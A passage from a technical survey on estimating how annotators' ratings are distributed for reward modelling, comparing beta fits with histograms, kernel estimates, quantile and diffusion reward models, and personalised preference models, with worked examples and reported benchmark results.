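A single component can also hide more than one group. If a U-shaped component covers 80% of the population and a hump in the middle covers the other 20%, the U-shaped component contains two opposed camps.

This matters mainly when a developer wants to train a separate reward model for each group or report that users fall into two types, and much less when the aim is only to describe the spread of ratings or predict new ones. The evidence for separate groups has to be a gap, with few annotators between them, and finding one takes many answers from each person. The DICES raters each judged 350 conversations, enough for a gap of any size to be visible. It isn't enough to assign annotators to components using half of their answers and find that the groups also differ on the other half. Random clicking would fail that check, but a population with one broad hump of strictness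 would pass it, because people who are stricter on one half tend to be stricter on the other.

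## Nonparametric estimates of the distribution

A nonparametric estimate isn't limited to a family of curves with a small, fixed number of parameters, so with enough data it can take any shape, unlike a single beta distribution. But most items have only a handful of ratings, and a very flexible estimate will fit the noise in them.

### Histograms on short scales

On a five-point scale, the simplest nonparametric estimate is a histogram of the share of annotators at each rating. It estimates a categorical distribution, which has four free parameters and can represent any population's ratings. A beta distribution divided into five intervals has two parameters, only two fewer, but it can't represent populations split into moderate camps or many lopsided populations.

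The drawback of nonparametric estimates is noise. If a share $p$ of the population gives a certain rating, the share in a random panel of $n$ annotators has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With five annotators and a true share of 50%, the standard error is 22 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes 100 annotators.

A beta of the wrong shape can therefore come closer to the truth than a histogram. Suppose the true shares are 10%, 35%, 10%, 35% and 10%, which no sliced beta can produce. A rough large-sample calculation of the total squared error gives a break-even point of about eight annotators. With fewer, the best-fitting beta is closer on average, because the error from its wrong shape is smaller than the histogram's sampling error. With 20 annotators, the histogram is clearly better.

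Small panels also allow only a few histograms. Zhang and Çöltekin point out that with three annotators, shares of one-third and two-thirds come up constantly just because of the arithmetic.

Their models learn from thousands of small histograms at once and predict one for each new text. A baseline trained on yes-or-no versions of the ratings ranked texts by disagreement almost as well. The correlation between its predicted variance and the actual variance was within 0.05 of the best histogram model's on all three datasets. But the histogram models predicted the size of the variance much more accurately on the five-point toxicity scale.

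### Kernel density estimates on sliders

Slider ratings rarely coincide, so a researcher has to smooth them before they show a shape. A kernel density estimate averages the small bell curves that Silverman's test places on the ratings:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $h$ is the bandwidth. A common rule of thumb sets $h$ to $1.06\,s\,n^{-1/5}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the ratings.

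This rule works well for a single hump but blurs separate camps. For example, a population might have two equal camps around 0.25 and 0.75, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 30 ratings, the rule gives a bandwidth of about 0.14, which makes the estimated camps nearly three times their true width. On average, the estimate puts 14% of the population in the middle fifth of the scale, which is actually almost empty. That is still better than the matched beta, which puts 25% there. A narrower bandwidth would suit this population better, but it would produce false peaks on a broad hump.

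The estimate also loses area at the ends of the scale. Half the area of a bell curve centred on a rating of 1 lies above 1, so if 20% of annotators give the top rating, the estimate accounts for only 10%. One remedy, reflection, folds the lost area back onto the scale. This restores the missing 10% but forces the curve to be flat at the ends, which is wrong if the true density climbs steeply there. Another remedy replaces the bell curves with narrow betas whose shape changes along the scale, so that no area falls outside it. These betas are used only for smoothing, so the estimate as a whole can still have any number of peaks.

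### Maximum likelihood for yes-probabilities

With yes/no data, the goal is to estimate the mixing distribution, which is the distribution of hidden yes-probabilities across annotators or items. Suppose each of $N$ units has $K$ answers, and $k_i$ of unit $i$'s answers are yes. The simplest estimate, a histogram of the raw shares $k_i/K$, exaggerates the spread. In the two-group population, half at 0.25 and half at 0.75, the yes-probabilities have a variance of 0.0625. With three answers per person, the raw shares have a variance of 0.125, because chance adds as much variation as the real differences do.

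The nonparametric maximum-likelihood estimate allows for this chance variation. It is the distribution $Q$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\int_0^1 x^{k_i}(1-x)^{K-k_i}\,dQ(x)$$

among all distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. In practice, researchers can divide the interval into a fine grid and use expectation-maximisation to find the share of the population at each grid point. Vinayak and colleagues note that the problem is convex, so it has no inferior local solutions of the kind that trap a mixture of betas.

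The best fit still needn't be unique, because $K$ answers per person determine only the distribution's first $K$ moments. With three answers per person, adding people can't distinguish the two-group population from Beta(1.5, 1.5). A third distribution, with 75% of people at 0.5, 12.5% who always say no and 12.5% who always say yes, fits equally well. A program's starting point determines which of the three it returns. A careful researcher would therefore report ranges rather than a single curve. In this example, the data are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 12.5% of people always saying yes.

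### How fast the error falls

Tian and colleagues instead estimate the same distribution by searching a grid for one whose moments match their moment estimates as closely as possible. With enough units, the error of this method, measured by the earth mover's distance, falls in proportion to $1/K$, the best possible rate. The error of the raw shares falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$.

Moment matching breaks down when $K$ is large compared with $\ln N$ (about 9 for 10,000 units), because the higher moments become too noisy. Maximum likelihood, which matches the $1/K$ rate for small $K$, still works there. Vinayak and colleagues prove that its error is then of order $1/\sqrt{K\ln N}$, and that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Their proof covers $K$ up to roughly $N^{2/9}$, though they expect the result to hold well beyond that.

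These rates describe how the error shrinks but give little indication of its size in a typical dataset. Tian and colleagues guarantee an error below $\pi/K$, plus a term for sampling error. With five answers per unit, $\pi/K$ is 0.63. Ignoring the data and placing the whole population at 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5, so the guarantee is useless with fewer than seven answers per unit.

The method does much better in practice. Tian and colleagues tested it on 25,156 airline flights, each with its own probability of leaving at least 15 minutes late. Every flight had at least 50 records, enough to closely approximate the true distribution. The method recovered that distribution accurately from only six or ten records per flight.

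Another of their examples treats each American county's results in the eight presidential elections from 1976 to 2004 as independent draws with a fixed probability of voting Republican. Many counties changed their politics over those years, so their probabilities weren't fixed. The same problem arises if an annotator judges eight comments that aren't equally offensive, and a more flexible mixing distribution doesn't solve it.

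### A mixture with no fixed number of components

A Dirichlet-process mixture combines components, such as bell curves or betas, without fixing their number in advance. It assigns annotators to components one at a time, with a prior that favours larger components. Suppose nine annotators have rated an item, with six in a component around 0.25 and three in one around 0.75, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Before the tenth rating arrives, the probabilities are 6/10 for the first component, 3/10 for the second and 1/10 for a new one. The chance of a new component depends on a setting called the concentration, which is 1 here. The method then multiplies each probability by how well that component predicts the rating. If the tenth annotator gives 0.80, the second component's density there is 4.8, against 1 for a new component that could be anywhere on the scale, so the annotator joins the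 second component with a probability of about 94%. A rating of 0.95 is four standard deviations from the second component's centre, so a new component is about 99% likely. With enough ratings, the prior has little effect on the overall curve, but it has a large effect for small panels. With a concentration of 1, the expected number of components among five annotators is 2.3 before any ratings are included. The number of components is also a poor estimate of how many kinds of people are in the population, since the method tends to add small, spurious components as the sample grows.

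### Quantile reward models

A quantile is the rating below which a given share of the population falls. A list of quantiles describes a distribution without assuming a family of curves. For example, if half the annotators give ratings near 0.25 and the other half near 0.75, the quantiles jump from about 0.25 to about 0.75 at the 50% mark.

Quantile regression predicts these values with a lopsided loss. For the quantile at level $\tau$, a prediction $q$ and an observed score $y$, the loss is

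$$L_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

At $\tau=0.9$, the loss for a prediction that is too low is nine times the loss for one that is too high by the same amount, so the best prediction has about 90% of the scores below it. For the ten ratings in the first worked example (0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9), a prediction of 0.6 gives the smallest loss at $\tau=0.25$.

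Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, built a reward model this way. He started with an ordinary reward model that others had trained from a language model with 8 billion parameters, and left it unchanged. It converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, from which separate linear models predict 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness, honesty and code readability. A second network takes only the prompt as input and sets the weight of each attribute. Dorka trained this network on preference pairs so that the preferred response would tend to have the higher average reward.

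On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better response, the quantile model scored 91.2. ArmoRM, a similar design that predicts one number per attribute, scored 90.8. Dorka suspects that his model handles conflicting annotations better, but he didn't test this explanation, and the 0.4-point gap could be due to chance. The quantile model scored slightly lower than ArmoRM on the safety questions, at 91.1 against 92.2.

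Dorka says that the model can represent conflicting preferences as separate peaks, but it combines attributes by averaging their quantiles, which can remove those peaks. Dorka calls the result a mixture. Suppose the two attributes that matter are helpfulness, with all its quantiles at 0.9, and harmlessness, with all its quantiles at 0.1. An equal mixture would have peaks at 0.1 and 0.9, but averaging the quantiles gives 0.5 at every level, which is a single spike. Averaging can preserve peaks that each attribute has separately, but it hides a conflict between attributes.

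### Whether the learned spread is disagreement

The training data generally contain one score per response for each attribute, so the model has to infer a distribution from single scores of different responses that the network represents similarly. The spread it learns therefore isn't really a spread over annotators rating the same response.

Suppose half of a set of programming answers work and half contain a subtle bug, and everybody agrees which are which. If the linear models can't detect the bug, their best prediction for every answer has two peaks, one at high scores and one at low scores, even though the annotators never disagree. This is the same error as pooling the ratings of different items, except that here which items are pooled depends on the network.

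In addition, people scored the data for only the five HelpSteer attributes and one safety attribute. Language models scored the data for the other 13, so some of the spread in those attributes may reflect the inconsistency of an AI judge. Dorka lists training on raw, conflicting annotations of the same response as future work.

Later work has addressed some of these problems. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* refines random noise into a reward in ten steps, rather than predicting a list of quantiles, and 32 such samples make up the estimated distribution. The paper criticises quantile models because their quantiles can cross (the 80% quantile may come out above the 90% one) and their tails are unstable. It reports an average of 66.2 across six benchmarks, compared with 64.1 for a quantile model, and attributes the gain to the new design. However, that quantile model was built on a newer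 base model, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. The gain also comes entirely from one benchmark. Without it, the quantile model leads by 64.7 to 63.9.

*Diffusion Reward Models* also compares the sampled rewards with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, but doesn't do this for the quantile model. For helpfulness, the average earth mover's distance was 0.80 points on the scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same overall histogram for every response. The diffusion model also did better than the baseline on this measure for correctness, but it did slightly worse on two other distance measures.

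The distances are hard to interpret because the panels are small. If opinion on a response follows the sliced Beta(1.5, 1.5), even the true distribution is on average 0.72 points from the ratings of four annotators. The model may also have smaller distances simply because it accounts for which responses are good, which the overall histogram can't do.

Counting the peaks is a more direct test of shape. The model's samples fell into separate clusters for 63% of responses with both high and low human ratings, but also for 38% of responses on which the annotators differed by at most one point. Most responses had such close ratings, so they account for nearly half of all the outputs with several clusters. Separate clusters are therefore more common when annotators disagree, but a developer couldn't rely on them to identify divided opinion.

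If a model gives each response a normal distribution of rewards, training on preference pairs alone can't determine the size of the spread. The probability that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their means relative to their combined spread, so doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves it unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds rough scores for individual responses to fix the scale. But those scores can come from another reward model or an AI judge, in which case the scale isn't that of human opinion. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses something similar to the histogram, with a probability for each of several ordered levels of quality.

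### Predicting each annotator

Another approach is to predict each annotator's response and pool the predictions. The pooled distribution can have any shape, and the individual predictions show who disagrees with whom, which a histogram does not.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict the judgement of each labeller in a dataset. A developer chooses the make-up of a jury, for instance how many seats go to people with certain characteristics. The system repeatedly draws juries that fit, predicts each member's judgement, averages the predictions within each jury and reports the median of those averages. This median can hide a split among labellers. With juries of twelve drawn from the two-group population, the averages have a standard deviation of only 0.07 around 0.5, so a typical jury's average is close to a position that nobody holds. The individual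 predictions still show the split, so developers should keep them.

Variational preference learning doesn't need a separate label for each person. As Dong and colleagues describe it, one network condenses a person's earlier choices into a hidden variable, and a second network uses this variable to predict how that person would value a new response. Drawing many values of the hidden variable gives a simulated population. Models of this type usually assume that the hidden variable follows a normal distribution, so they still rely on a parametric family. But this restricts the ratings much less than fitting a beta distribution to them, because the second network can turn a distribution with one peak into one with several.

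Pooled predictions are too narrow if they are only best guesses. If the model explains a quarter of the variance between annotators in the two-group population, its best guesses have a variance of about 0.016 instead of 0.0625, which looks like near-consensus. To avoid this, the model has to predict a range of likely answers for each person, and the researcher has to draw from that range before pooling.

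Information about an individual user helps a system most when users disagree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) illustrates this with a game in which a system must choose between two responses, A and B. If half the users prefer A with probability 0.75 and the other half prefer B with probability 0.75, the system will be right 50% of the time without information about the user's preferences and 75% of the time with it.

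### How much data each person must provide

Recent results suggest that a few choices per person are enough to improve predictions noticeably, provided the model can also learn from other people. *P-GenRM* (2026) tests a personalised reward model on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare AI systems. The model predicted new choices correctly 60% of the time with one earlier choice per user, 65% with two and 73% with three. A fourth brought no further gain. Grouping users around 50 typical profiles added less than two percentage points.

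*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) models each person's reward as a weighted combination of a few shared reward functions, so the method only has to estimate the weights for a new user. With fewer than ten answers from that user, it improved a standard measure of predictive accuracy by 10% to 15% over a single model for everyone. Training a separate model for each user did poorly with so little data.

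Dong and colleagues had tens of thousands of choices per person, and found that separate models were second only to a method that shared information across users. For new users who provided between 30 and 300 choices, the best method came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on 100,000 choices each. But these users were simulated by blending existing reward models, and they were perfectly consistent. Real people change their minds, so they would probably have to answer more questions.

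Simulating users can also fix the shape of the preference distribution in advance. *CoPL* (2025) tests a method on two groups of simulated users with eight choices per user, and on four groups with 16 choices per user. The researchers created the groups by giving them different priorities, so good results would show that the method can find groups when they exist, but not that real annotators form groups.

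Three or ten choices may be enough to predict someone's next choice but too few to estimate the shape of the population's distribution. A model that places everyone a little too close to the average can still pick the right response most of the time. None of these accuracy figures measure whether the pooled predictions have the right number of peaks.

### Borrowing from other items and people

A histogram or kernel estimate made from one item's ratings is so noisy because it uses no data from other items. The simplest remedy is to mix in the average histogram of the whole dataset. Suppose five annotators rate a comment 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, and each of the five possible ratings gets 20% across all comments. If the average counts for five votes, the estimated shares for this comment, from 0 to 4, are 10%, 30%, 10%, 40% and 10%. If it counts for 50, they are 18%, 22%, 18%,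 24% and 18%, and the split between the two camps is barely visible.

A researcher can estimate the right weight from how much more the comments' histograms differ than they would by chance. But a single weight suits only typical comments. If nearly all comments produce similar histograms, the weight will be high, and the estimate for the rare comment that really divides people will look like the estimates for the rest.

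The other methods borrow in different ways, and each relies on an assumption that takes the place of the beta.

| Method | What it borrows | What it assumes instead of a beta |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed histogram | The dataset's average histogram | An item probably resembles the average item |
| Nonparametric maximum likelihood | The answer counts of all units | A unit's answers are independent, with one fixed probability |
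| Dirichlet-process mixture fitted to many items | A common set of components | The same few patterns of rating recur across items |
| Quantile or diffusion reward model | Scores of similar responses | Responses that look alike to the network receive the same spread of ratings |
| Models of individual annotators | A person's other choices, and other people's | Tastes carry over from one item to the next |

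Most of these assumptions are more believable than the claim that opinion on every item follows a beta distribution, but they are harder to check. You can see that a fitted beta misses a peak by plotting it over the ratings, but a plot won't show that a neural network has modeled a difference in quality as a difference of opinion.

The check requires many ratings of each response. A researcher could collect 100 ratings for each of a few hundred responses, keep them out of training, and compare the predicted distributions with the actual ones. The comparison should include a single beta fitted to five of each response's ratings, because with so few ratings even a beta of the wrong shape can be hard to improve on.

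## When the wrong shape changes a decision

A beta distribution matched to a population's mean and variance gets those two numbers right even when its shape fits the population badly. The poor fit can affect a decision only if the decision depends on something other than the mean and variance.

### Decisions that use only the average

Li and colleagues assign a fixed reward to each of their six labels and train their language model on the average, weighted by the share of annotators who chose each label. The rewards include 1 for "helpful, harmless", 0.5 for "neutral helpful, harmless", −1 for "not helpful, harmless" and −3 for "not helpful, harmful". Very different patterns of opinion can produce the same average.

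| Annotators' labels | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% "neutral helpful, harmless" | 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% "helpful, harmless", 25% "not helpful, harmless" | 0.75 − 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 87.5% "helpful, harmless", 12.5% "not helpful, harmful" | 0.875 − 0.375 | 0.5 |

Nobody objects to the first response, while one person in eight finds the third both useless and harmful. The only other term in the training objective penalizes moving too far from the original language model and doesn't depend on the annotators. A reward model that failed to distinguish these three patterns would therefore do no damage.

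Li and colleagues also state that the response favoured by a larger share of the population gets the higher reward, but this isn't always true. Suppose everyone finds response A neutral, while 70% find response B helpful and 30% find it unhelpful, and nobody finds either harmful. Then 70% of people favour B, but its reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, against 0.5 for A. This can happen because the reward is an average, which depends on how much people gain or lose as well as on how many favour each response.

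A developer who wants only the average doesn't need a beta distribution either. Averaging the raw ratings is simpler, and fitting a beta by moment matching requires that average anyway.

### Labels that are right on average

Some training methods need nothing more than a correct average. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, study labels between 0 and 1 that record how far an annotator favours the first of two answers. They assume only that the labels average out to the share of the population that prefers that answer. If $Z$ is the label and $p$ is the model's predicted share, the loss is

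$$-Z\ln p-(1-Z)\ln(1-p).$$

This loss is linear in $Z$, so its expected value depends only on the average label. Annotators restricted to 0 and 1 might give 70% ones, meaning they prefer the first answer, and 30% zeros. With a "same" option worth 0.5, they might give 40% ones and 60% halves. Both sets average 0.7, so with unlimited data both lead to a prediction of 0.7.

With limited data, the finer labels have an advantage because they are less noisy. In this example the variance of a label is 0.21 without the "same" option and 0.06 with it. Liu and colleagues tested the effect by training two small language models as reward models. When the labels went from two levels to five, accuracy on RewardBench, which differs from the training data, rose from 76.7% to 81.0% for one model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for the other. But a larger reward model generated all the labels, and the researchers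 constructed them to be right on average, so the experiment doesn't test whether people's labels would be right on average.

Averaging people's labels could easily misrepresent which answer most of them prefer. Suppose 60% of annotators think answer A is slightly better, which counts as 0.75, and 40% think B is much better, which counts as 0. The average label is 0.45, so the model learns that most people prefer B. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer. This would correct the average, but annotators would have to estimate public opinion rather than report their own.

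A related problem arises when annotators choose between answers instead of rating them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard training on such choices ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average rating. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose 80% of users rate an answer 0.6 without the grant information and 0.5 with it, while the other 20% rate it 0 without and 1 with. Including the information raises the average rating from 0.48 to 0.60, but 80% of users choose the answer without it, so the reward model scores that answer higher.

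The two rankings agree if the variation between people has the same distribution for every response and is independent across responses. Without a condition like this, no method can always recover the ranking by average rating from choices alone. A beta fitted to ratings keeps the right average even if its shape is wrong, so a researcher with ratings can be better off than one with unlimited choice data.

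### Thresholds, low quantiles and the worst-off

Other decisions depend on one part of the distribution. The table compares panels B and C from the first worked example with the beta that matches both. Half of panel B is at 0.25 and half at 0.75. In panel C, one person in eight is at 0, one in eight is at 1 and the rest are at 0.5.

| Decision | Quantity it needs | Panel B | Panel C | Beta(1.5, 1.5) |
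|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank responses by overall quality | Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Send the most disputed responses for review | Standard deviation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Withhold responses that many people dislike | Share below 0.3 | 50% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Withhold responses that many people strongly dislike | Share below 0.2 | 0% | 12.5% | 14% |
| Avoid a very bad reception | 10th percentile | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 |
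| Protect the less satisfied half | Average of the lower half | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.29 |

The beta is exactly right in the first two rows and can be badly wrong in the next three. For panel B, it gives half the true share of people below 0.3, but it also predicts some people below 0.2 when there are none. A small change in the threshold can therefore turn an underestimate of dissatisfaction into an overestimate.

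A developer might withhold any response that more than a set share of people would rate below 0.3. For panel B's response, the beta's error changes the decision only when that limit is between 25% and 50%. If the limit is a third, a developer who uses the beta releases the response when the rule should have blocked it. If it is a fifth, the developer blocks the response with either estimate.

The last row is more reassuring, since the beta is off by only 0.04 for panel B. It does worse for smaller groups. No group of panel B's annotators, however small, averages below 0.25, whereas the least satisfied tenth of the beta averages 0.09. A curve of any shape also describes only ratings, so it can't show whether the people at the bottom are students from poor families or a random mix. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) addresses unfairness to particular groups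 by treating their conflicting preferences as separate objectives. Its method searches for Pareto-optimal systems, in which no change could serve one group better without serving another worse.

### How many ratings it takes to beat the beta

The raw share of annotators below the threshold is an alternative to the beta's estimate. For the two-group population, the beta's estimate of the share below 0.3 is off by 25 percentage points, and more data won't reduce that error. The raw share has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt n$, which is 25 points with four annotators, so it is more accurate than the beta's estimate with five or more.

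Even this comparison favours the beta, because it assumes the researcher knows the population's mean and variance. If the researcher has to estimate them from the same four ratings, the beta's typical error rises to about 31 points (counting a unanimous panel as a single spike), which is already larger than the raw share's error.

If the population really is a beta, the fitted beta estimates the share below 0.3 more accurately than the raw share does, because it uses how far each rating is from 0.3 as well as which side it falls on. The table shows the typical error of both methods, in percentage points, when opinion follows Beta(1.5, 1.5) and the true share is 25%. The figures for the beta are approximate, especially with five annotators.

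| Annotators | Two groups: raw share | Two groups: fitted beta | True beta: raw share | True beta: fitted beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 29 | 19 | 16 |
| 20 | 11 | 26 | 10 | 8 |
| 100 | 5 | 25 | 4 | 4 |

With 20 annotators, using the beta instead of the raw share reduces the error by about two points if preferences follow a beta distribution, but adds about 15 points if the population has two tight groups. Two tight groups are an extreme case, though. If preferences within each group have a standard deviation of 0.05, 42% of the population lies below 0.3, and the matched beta puts 26% there. Adding annotators doesn't reduce that 16-point error, while the raw share's error falls below 16 points with about ten annotators.

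The fitted beta also helps more when an opinion is rare. Under Beta(1.5, 1.5), only 1.9% of people lie below 0.05, and a panel of 20 will usually contain none of them. Estimating the size of such a small group from the raw share takes more than twice as many annotators as estimating it equally well from the fitted beta. But the beta's estimate comes almost entirely from its assumed shape, since there are few or no ratings in that region to check it against.

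### A normal curve and a free distribution compared

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on whether the distribution's shape matters in a reward model, although their two-parameter family is the normal, not the beta. They wanted to detect hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the model's input, such as who the annotator is. One of their models treats the reward for each response as normally distributed and predicts its mean and variance. The other, the categorical model, predicts a separate probability for each of several evenly spaced reward values, so its distribution can take any shape.

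They trained both on pairs of chatbot responses from a public Anthropic dataset. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half the pairs and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers combined the two halves and gave the models no label showing which half a pair came from, so the annotators' instructions became the hidden context.

To measure the effect of hidden context, they calculated how much of the total variation in reward comes from differences between responses. They attribute the rest, which is the spread within each response's distribution, to hidden context.

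| Training data | Normal model | Categorical model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both models detected the change, as expected for a quantity that depends only on means and variances. The absolute values are harder to use. The categorical model scored 0.53 on the harmlessness data alone, and the normal model scored the same on the combined data, so a developer with one dataset couldn't tell from a single score whether the data contained conflicting instructions.

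The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test paired a safe response with a harmful one, and the model failed if it scored the harmful one higher. A risk-averse version scored each response by the 0.01 quantile of its distribution instead of by the mean.

| Model trained on both kinds of data | Score used | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response on harmless prompts |
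|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | Single value | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal | 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

With only the means, both distributional models did worse than the ordinary one on jailbreaks. Using the low quantile helped both, but it helped the categorical model much more. This fits the idea that shape matters for decisions about the bottom of a distribution. The 0.01 quantile of a normal curve is always its mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, so the normal model gives the same score to any two responses with the same mean and variance, even if a few annotators strongly dislike one and none strongly dislike the other.

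Unlike a normal curve, a beta has fixed ends and can form a U, so it could describe a response that is excellent by one standard and terrible by the other. The experiment therefore isn't evidence against the beta in particular. The researchers also created the conflict deliberately, by mixing two sets of instructions. Their experiment shows what a flexible distribution can do with a sharp conflict, but provides little evidence of how often annotators create one themselves.

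### Later tests on real disagreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues later tested the 2023 training method for the normal model on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where the disagreement came from annotators. The method picked the response that annotators preferred only 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, compared with about 65% and 68% for ordinary reward models. It ranked a strongly divisive pair above a pair with high agreement only 55% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2.

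They then kept the normal curve but changed the training. The original used only the winner of each comparison, while their version also uses ties and the strength of each preference, and accounts for annotators' tendency to judge similar responses alike. Accuracy rose to 66% and 68%, and the detection of divisive pairs rose to 62% and 58%. Most of the original's poor accuracy therefore came from its training, not from the normal shape.

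On HelpSteer2, their five-score model detected divisive pairs better than the revised normal model but picked the preferred response slightly less often (66% against 68%). With 500 test pairs, the difference in accuracy could be chance. Still, the results are consistent with the extra freedom helping to describe disagreement without improving predictions of the average preference.

*Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction in its benchmarks. It gives the risk-neutral benchmark only the true average preferences and the risk-averse benchmark the full distributions.

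### Giving different people different answers

A developer might respond to disagreement by giving different people different answers. The distribution of ratings for each answer isn't enough to decide whether this would help. Suppose answers A and B both have half the population at 0.25 and half at 0.75. If the same people like both answers, personalisation gains nothing. If everyone who dislikes A likes B, personalisation raises the average rating from 0.5 to 0.75. Each answer has the same distribution in both cases, so replacing a badly fitting beta with a perfect histogram wouldn't help the developer tell them apart.

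*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) objects that the 2023 method can describe the range of opinion about a response but can't predict what a particular user wants. In one of the paper's tests, simulated users cared about either helpfulness or honesty. The personalised model, which draws on each user's earlier choices, predicted new choices correctly 75% of the time, while the distributional model and an ordinary reward model were each correct 50% of the time.

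The size of that gap is a result of the test, from which Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which the two kinds of user agreed. On the remaining pairs, any model without information about the user would be right about half the time, even if it represented the population's preferences perfectly. The result shows that information about the user is valuable, but it isn't evidence that the distributional model had the wrong shape.

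Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider three responses to a divided vote: treat the disagreement as noise, personalise, or ask people for more information. Anonymous forced choices can't show which response is right, because an even vote may come from indecision, firmly opposed groups, or people who wanted to answer "neither". Repeated comparisons are more informative than separate ratings because they show whether the same people keep preferring A to B.

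Asking the same annotators twice reveals groups with stable preferences. If the values in the two-group population are probabilities of choosing A, two different people disagree 50% of the time, and one person's two answers disagree 37.5% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this 12.5-point gap measures the lasting differences between people. Letting annotators abstain shows how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested their rule for choosing an action only on simulated data that matched their assumptions.

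Their measure of lasting disagreement is a variance, so the matched beta gives the same value as the two groups. The estimated benefit of personalisation hardly changes either. Giving each person the answer they are more likely to choose raises a system's success rate from 50% to 75% for the two groups and to 71% for the beta. The wrong shape would reverse the decision only if the smallest gain that justified personalising were between 21 and 25 percentage points.

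### The beta as a deliberate simplification

Someone may fit a beta because it gives them two numbers that are easy to predict, store and compare, and may accept some error in return, even if they don't believe that opinion follows a beta exactly. Pinitas and Maglogiannis, for instance, use the beta while conceding its limits.

This is a good defence when the decision depends on the mean and variance, as in ranking responses by average rating, selecting the most disputed ones for review, or estimating whether people differ enough to make personalisation worthwhile. It also holds for predictions that are insensitive to shape, such as the next vote on a moderated comment, and for many panels of five or fewer, where a more flexible estimate would often be no more accurate.

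The defence of a single beta is much weaker for estimates of a low quantile or the share of people below a threshold, because these depend on the part of the curve that a single beta gets wrong. It doesn't apply at all to claims about the population's shape, such as the claim that annotators form a single group because the fitted beta has a single hump.

Problems can also arise when one team chooses a beta because it needs only averages, and another team later uses the stored parameters to estimate how many people would find a response offensive. Storing the individual ratings alongside alpha and beta would avoid this and take little extra space. The original team can also check whether the beta is adequate by taking a few hundred items with many ratings each, making the decision from both the fitted beta and the raw ratings, and counting how often the two decisions differ.
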